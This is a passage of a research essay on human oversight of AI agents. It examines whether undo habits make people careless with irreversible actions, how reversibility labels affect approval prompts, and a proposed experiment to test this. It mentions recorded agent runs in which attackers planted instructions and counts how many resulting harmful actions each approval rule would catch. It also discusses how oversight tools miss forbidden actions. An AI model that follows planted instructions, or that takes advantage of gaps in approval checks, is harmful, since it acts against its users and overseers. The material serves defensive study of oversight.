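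People's sense of when to check may not be a good guide either. Participants wanted fewer checks for tasks they considered simple, such as adding groceries to a cart, but agents often failed at the shopping task.

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether labelling actions by reversibility would reduce the number of approval prompts. They applied several rules to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often each rule would have triggered a prompt. The recordings included 1,209 harmless runs and others in which an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of the successful attacks.

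| When the software asks | Approval requests in harmless runs | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Only for actions that seem severe | 1,087 | 9 |
| For any action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| By reversibility class, with a check for possible leaks | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, but saving copies of eligible files first | 1,903 | 29 |

Using reversibility classes to decide when to ask produced nine more requests than asking before every change. The increase came from the check for leaks, which treats visiting a web page as a possible way to send data out. When Waghmare and Sufi treated these visits as ordinary reading, the count fell to 1,891, four fewer than asking before every change, and the number of harmful actions paused fell to 18. So the reversibility classes barely reduced requests in these runs, although the check for leaks caught more attacks.

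The results might differ for a coding agent that works mostly on private files, since more of its changes would be restorable. Even if labels don't reduce the number of prompts, they could change what the prompts look like. An interface could use a one-line request for a compensable action and keep the full description and re-entry step for an irreversible one.

Reducing prompts doesn't necessarily improve decisions either. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules for plain categories such as "delete something" saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18.0 for those who approved every action. But they let through more actions they had not asked for, and the time they saved was uncertain once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

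An interface can also show so many notices that people miss the important one. Bansal, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, recommend that agents get permission before irreversible or otherwise costly actions, and perhaps take other actions without asking. They imagine an agent that manages someone's social media and reports every small change. Among dozens of updates, the user misses one about a rescheduled post, which then appears during a sensitive event and causes a backlash.

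A user could get used to a new warning for irreversible actions, as she did to the old prompt. This would happen if the software showed the warning for every email and the agent handled correspondence all day. Habituation can also spread from ordinary notifications to warnings that resemble them, so the new warning should look different and require a different response.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems show more clearly whether an action can be undone. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only be tired. A "don't ask again" button is therefore poorly suited to irreversible actions.

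### When the notice is wrong

All these designs depend on the software identifying irreversible actions, and it sometimes makes mistakes. Unnecessary warnings waste people's time and lead them to ignore other warnings. A missing warning can be worse, because people may assume that an unlabelled action is safe.

This could cancel out the benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user catches 40% of harmful irreversible actions without labels. With labels, she catches 60% of those that are labeled but only 10% of those that aren't.

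| Share of irreversible actions the software labels | Harmful actions she catches, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 57.5 |
| 60% | 40 |
| 40% | 30 |

In this example, labels do more harm than good if the software recognises fewer than 60% of irreversible actions. The threshold depends on how much the user relaxes when there is no label, which nobody seems to have measured for agents.

Language models can do fairly well at identifying a tool's effects from its description. Yan had one sort 100 unfamiliar tools by what their descriptions suggested they could do. It agreed with human reviewers about the main effect for 90% of the tools, but about the complete set of effects for only 69%. The complete set matters because a tool that mainly creates a calendar event may also email everyone invited.

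Hossain and colleagues built software that traces an agent's earlier steps. It correctly flagged 107 of 120 forbidden actions, reported that it couldn't tell in six cases, and missed the other seven. A user would at least have a reason to look more closely at the six uncertain cases, but in the seven it missed, a prompt might have looked complete while leaving out the fact that mattered. Hossain and colleagues say the next step is to show people deliberately wrong summaries and measure whether they notice.

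Falsely promising that an action can be undone is especially dangerous because it gives people a reason not to check. The error can also be hard to spot, since the promise may be true most of the time. Waghmare and Sufi tested the usual way of undoing a commit (a recorded change) in Git and found that it normally restored everything they measured. When the commit completed a merge of two versions of a project, though, undoing it restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress.

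They conclude that an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. Someone also has to have tested the recovery method. A prompt could therefore show "You can restore these three files from a copy until Friday" only after the software has made the copy, and separately list anything the copy doesn't cover.

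## How could the hypothesis be tested?

In the most direct test, some people would practise with undo and others without it, and then everyone would supervise the same agent. If undo habits weaken oversight, the people who practised with undo should miss more of the agent's irreversible mistakes, and a clear reminder that the actions are permanent should narrow the gap. This experiment is a proposal, and its numbers are design choices or invented examples.

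### The proposed experiment

Participants look after the order archive of a small online shop. They have to delete finished orders but keep any with an unpaid balance. The archive lists only names and dates, so they must open an order to see whether the customer still owes money. The session takes about half an hour:

1. Participants sort orders themselves for 15 minutes and earn a small amount for each one, so it pays to work quickly. After every ten orders, the software lists any unpaid orders they deleted. Half of the participants, chosen at random, can restore these with one click. The others can't, and lose 20p for each.
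2. An agent takes over the sorting. Participants read whether they can restore the orders it deletes, and must answer a question about this correctly before they continue.
3. The agent proposes 40 deletions, one at a time. Participants can allow or refuse each one, and can open the order first. One proposal is wrong because the customer still owes money.
4. Participants answer a few questions, including whether they thought they could restore the agent's deletions.

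During the third step, the software keeps a copy of every deleted order for half of the participants. These participants can restore orders at the end, when a list of unpaid balances arrives. For the other half, deletion is permanent. Half of each group see only the prompt "Delete this order?", while the rest also see "You can restore this order later" or "You can't restore this order", whichever is true. Combining the two kinds of practice, two kinds of deletion and two kinds of prompt makes eight groups.

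Permanent and reversible deletions differ only in whether a copy exists. Nobody outside the shop sees either kind, and in every group a wrong deletion that still stands at the end costs the participant £2. All participants also see the same number of prompts and the same agent error rate. Pochampally and colleagues, whose email task differed from their other tasks in more than reversibility, call for an experiment that holds stakes constant in this way. They would also vary whether other people see the action, and a later version of this experiment could do the same.

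The signal doesn't include the unpaid balance. If it did, people could spot the error without opening the order, and the experiment would test how well they read warnings.

Checking also has to be worth the effort, or participants would be right to ignore the signal. With one wrong proposal in 40, allowing a permanent deletion unchecked costs an average of 5p. If participants earn £12 an hour, the five seconds it takes to open an order are worth about 1.7p. So opening the orders is worthwhile when deletion is permanent, but not when one click at the end can fix the mistake.

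The design borrows from two earlier studies. O'Hara and Payne changed only the undo command in their slide-jump puzzle, and here too the practice screens differ only in whether people can restore what they delete. The move from practice to a common test follows the memory experiment by Patrick and colleagues, in which people trained with or without a delay and then did the same ten rounds. According to the Psychonomic Society, a third group did those rounds with no training. The undo experiment needs such a group too, because a gap between the two trained groups could mean that undo made people careless, or that losing money in practice made the others unusually careful.

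### Scoring people's decisions

Researchers need a clear standard to score a refusal as right or wrong. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that reviewers agreed only moderately about the risk of 125 agent actions, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some people may also find a result acceptable despite noticing the agent's mistake, as one participant did in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

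Using an unpaid balance avoids this problem because the instructions explicitly forbid deleting orders that have one. Yan similarly distinguished what a task required from what a participant preferred. Someone who asks an agent to book a taxi may still want to approve the payment, but if they refuse it, the agent can't book the taxi.

Researchers would mainly measure how long participants take over each decision, whether they open the order, whether they refuse the wrong deletion, and how many of the 39 sound deletions they refuse. After a refusal, participants would also choose a reason, so that researchers can recognise a lucky guess.

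More elaborate measurements may not add much. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded programmers' eye movements with smart glasses and their heart activity and breathing with a watch, but none of these reliably showed whether someone would fix a hidden defect. Time was more informative, including time spent not typing. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have used the extra pauses to read or think, so counting clicks alone could overlook careful people.

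Each participant tended to rate her own thoroughness higher on tasks where she had checked more. But people who gave themselves high ratings in general did not check more than others, so these ratings would be a poor way to compare the undo groups.

The payment also has to discourage participants from refusing everything. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests AI supervisors under a rule that penalises them for letting a mistake through or for interrupting an agent that was going to succeed. The proposed experiment could do the same by charging participants 10p for each sound deletion they refuse. Refusing all 40 proposals would then cost £3.90, more than the £2 cost of allowing them all when deletion is permanent.

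### What each explanation predicts

Both practice groups answer the same prompts from the same agent, so fatigue, rarity and trust should affect them about equally. The table shows what each explanation predicts when deletion is permanent.

| Explanation | Effect of practising with undo | Effect of a clear signal | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo habit | People open fewer orders and miss more errors | The gap between practice groups narrows | They miss errors even though they know that deletion is permanent |
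| Fatigue | None | Similar in both groups, if any | Both groups miss more errors late in the session |
| Rarity | None | Similar in both groups, if any | Both groups catch more when errors are common |
| Justified trust | None | Similar in both groups, if any | Both groups check more after seeing the agent fail |
| Not knowing that deletion is permanent | None, unless practice leads people to expect undo | More errors caught by anyone who didn't know | Many people later say they thought they could restore the order |

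Placing the wrong proposal early for some people and late for others would test for fatigue. Testing for rarity and trust would require extra groups that see more errors or work with a less reliable agent.

The decisive result would look something like this, with invented percentages for the wrong deletions that people refuse:

| Practice | Plain prompt | Clear signal |
|---|---|---|
| Without undo | 75% | 75% |
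| With undo | 60% | 75% |

Practising with undo lowers the share by 15 percentage points, and the signal in the prompt removes the difference. The signal's effect matters because people who practise without undo have more reason to open orders, so they may become better at spotting unpaid balances. A signal would not remove a difference in skill, but it should help if people aren't bothering to look.

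Participants must show beforehand that they know whether deletion is permanent, but some may forget or expect the agent's deletions to work like their own. Their answers at the end would help distinguish this misunderstanding from habit, but they are imperfect evidence because participants who have just lost £2 may prefer to say they were misinformed.

If the undo group checks as carefully as everyone else once deletion is permanent, researchers should first find out whether that group opened fewer orders during practice. If it didn't, the practice created no careless habit, so the experiment couldn't show whether one carries over. If it did, the result would be good evidence against harmful carry-over.

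The groups with reversible deletions also test whether a signal slows people down just because it adds a line to the prompt. If it does, "You can restore this order later" should make people check more too.

### Better judgment or more suspicion?

A group may refuse more wrong actions because it recognises them better, or because it refuses more actions of every kind. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates these two explanations.

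The theory assumes that each proposal looks more or less suspicious to the person judging it. Wrong proposals look more suspicious on average, but some sound ones look worse than some wrong ones. The person refuses whatever looks more suspicious than her threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average wrong proposal and the average sound one, measured in standard deviations:

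d′ = z(share of wrong actions refused) − z(share of sound actions refused)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 60% becomes 0.253, 75% becomes 0.674 and 5% becomes −1.645. If people refuse 60% of wrong actions and 5% of sound ones, d′ is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.90. If they refuse 75% of wrong actions and the same 5% of sound ones, d′ rises to about 2.32.

| Group | Wrong actions refused | Sound actions refused | d′ |
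|---|---|---|---|
| Practised with undo | 60% | 5% | 1.90 |
| Practised without undo | 75% | 5% | 2.32 |
| More suspicious than the first group | 75% | 11% | 1.90 |
| More permissive than the second group | 60% | 2% | 2.31 |

The third group catches as many wrong actions as the second, but it also refuses more than twice as many sound ones. It is no better than the first group at telling wrong actions from sound ones.

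The fourth group misses as many errors as the first despite its high sensitivity, because it allows actions that look doubtful. Undo habits could lower sensitivity, because someone who stops opening orders has less to go on. They could also change the threshold, because someone used to fixing problems later may notice something odd and allow the action anyway. The record of which orders people opened would help show which of these happened. Each person sees only one wrong action, so d′ can measure the sensitivity of a group but not of an individual.

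### How many people it would take

If each person makes one critical decision, the study needs about 152 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 75% at the two-sided 5% significance level.

That is enough to compare the two kinds of practice, but not to show that a signal reduces the gap between them. The experiment needs about 280 people per group if the signal eliminates a 15-point gap, as in the example above, and about 1,165 per group if it only halves the gap.

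Eight groups of 280 people, plus a group of 280 with no practice, would make a large study of 2,520 people, though Anthropic has already tested 1,053 people with a dangerous command. A smaller first stage could compare only the two practice groups, with permanent deletions and plain prompts. If 304 people showed no gap between the groups, researchers might not need to run the rest of the study.

Planting more errors would produce more data from each person. Hossain and colleagues obtained 960 decisions from 80 people this way, but half of the proposals in their study were forbidden. People who see that many bad proposals may become unusually alert, and Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary how often bad proposals appear.

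Researchers should also publicly register their main comparison before they collect data. With eight groups and several measures, they could easily find some difference by chance and treat it as the one they were looking for. Yan registered the main analyses in advance, but later recruited extra people for only one of the three permission designs. This weakened the random assignment, so Yan also reported results for the original sample alone. The undo experiment should keep assigning people to every group until recruitment ends.

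### Planting errors that people will believe

Airport screening systems have long inserted images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real passengers' bags, then notified the screener that the threat was fictional. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners judge 600 of these images from a European airport. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they estimated that 34% contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

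Screeners at that airport detected 88% of the planted threats, but this may overstate how well they would detect real ones, since some of the images looked fake. An agent experiment could have the same problem if the wrong proposal stands out from the others.

One solution is to copy real agent errors. *When Should Users Check?* did this with a simulated shopping agent that failed to replace an out-of-stock item. The simulation kept the agent's speed and accuracy the same for every participant. The study varied where the error appeared and included one trial without an error, so that participants wouldn't always expect one.

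Errors also differ in difficulty. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed the hidden defect in 75% of attempts at one task but only 8% at another. If one undo group got easier errors, it would look more careful than it was, so every group needs the same mix of easy and hard errors.

Planting errors can also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among L-like shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary images contained one. When the researchers added 50 practice images and told students whether each contained a T, the students found more Ts in the ordinary images. Later experiments suggested that the extra images made targets seem more common and mainly helped people find targets similar to the planted ones. Similarly, users who keep seeing planted wrong deletions by an agent might get better at catching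 wrong deletions but not wrong emails.

### A trial in a working agent

A company could test reversibility labels with people doing their own work. Users would volunteer for an eight-week trial, and the software would randomly give half of them ordinary prompts and the other half prompts with accurate labels. Occasionally the agent would propose a harmful action as a test, such as permanently deleting a folder that the user still needs. If the user allowed the action, the software would block it. Either way, the software would immediately tell the user that the proposal was a test.

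Assigning labels by user works better than assigning them by prompt, since someone who sees labels only some of the time might assume that unlabelled actions are safe. Waghmare and Sufi say they have not shown that their reversibility classes reduce harm in practice, and this trial could provide some evidence.

If a user answers 100 prompts a day, one test in every 500 prompts means about one a week, or eight over the trial. One person's decisions tend to be alike, so eight from the same user provide less information than eight from different users. If the correlation between them is 0.3, they provide about as much information as 2.6 independent decisions. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 75% would then take about 59 users per group, while detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% would take about 570.

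This trial would show whether labels help, but not whether undo habits caused the problem. To test that without taking undo away from anyone, the company could also remind a random half of users that they can rewind file edits. If relying on undo makes people careless, the reminded users should catch fewer of the irreversible test errors. The comparison would be informative only if the reminder led people to use or rely on rewinding more.

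Planted errors can represent only failures that somebody has thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents are too flexible for anyone to list all their possible failures in advance. A user might learn to catch wrong deletions and still miss a kind of mistake that nobody planted.

### Before and after a rewind function

Researchers could also study what happens when a company adds a rewind function to an existing agent. Wu and colleagues recommend such functions so that developers can undo unwanted effects "instead of catching every problem before approval". If users applied this reasoning too broadly, they would probably also spend less time on approval prompts for actions that the function can't reverse.

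A simple comparison before and after the change would be misleading, because the agent may improve or users may get tired of its prompts in the same months. It would be better to compare users who have the function with users who are still waiting for it. With invented figures for the average time people spend on each irreversible action:

| Users | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the rewind function | 6.0 seconds | 4.8 seconds | −1.2 seconds |
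| Still waiting for it | 6.0 seconds | 5.5 seconds | −0.5 seconds |

The estimated effect of the rewind function is a drop of 0.7 seconds. This estimate is trustworthy only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the function. If enthusiastic users get the function first, they may have been speeding up anyway. The company could solve this by releasing the function to users in random order.

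Even then, faster approval doesn't necessarily mean worse oversight. Wu and colleagues found that developers who watch the agent's output and interrupt when necessary review its approval requests less closely. They may have shifted their checking from the requests to the output. The records would also rarely show which approved actions were wrong. Since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited agent actions, researchers would probably need the company's own logs.

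### What a laboratory cannot reproduce

Nearly everyone in the proposed experiment will have used undo for years, and 15 minutes of practice can't erase that habit. If both groups rarely checked, and at similar rates, the old habit might still be responsible. If the undo group checked less, the effect might disappear by the next day. Inviting some participants back a day later would test this.

Losing £2 is also different from losing a year of lecture notes. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked more closely when a task mattered. The experiment might therefore make people look more careless than they would be with their own files. But it could also make them look more careful, because they know that researchers are watching and half an hour may be too short for them to get bored.

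Researchers can make the loss feel more real by giving participants something of their own to protect. For example, participants could spend ten minutes designing a poster, and the agent could then tidy the folder that contains it. Actions in a closed environment, such as the test email account in Pochampally and colleagues' study, can have real effects without harming anyone outside it.

### Deception and consent

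The researchers can be honest with participants about permanence. When participants read that they can't restore a deleted order, this is true, and a wrong deletion costs them £2. The researchers would also tell them that the agent sometimes makes mistakes.

The researchers would have to withhold until the end that they planted the error and that the study is about undo. Participants who knew either fact might look for the error much harder than usual. Withholding this is still a form of deception, so the researchers should explain it afterwards and let participants withdraw their data. Yan's consent form used similarly neutral wording, describing a study of collaboration with an AI assistant. Yan's study had no formal review because Yan had no access to an ethics board, but an experiment that deliberately misleads people should be formally reviewed.

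It would be harder to justify telling people that an agent had permanently deleted their photographs while the researchers secretly kept a copy, because even though the loss would feel real, it could cause serious distress. Researchers should also never tell users of a working agent that they can undo an action when they can't.

In the field trial, users would agree beforehand to occasional test errors without knowing when they would appear, and they would need to know who would see their results. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that at many airports, screeners who detect too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. An employer might similarly want to judge staff by how many of an agent's planted errors they miss. People who volunteered to test a label have not agreed to that, so the company should not give their individual results to their employers.
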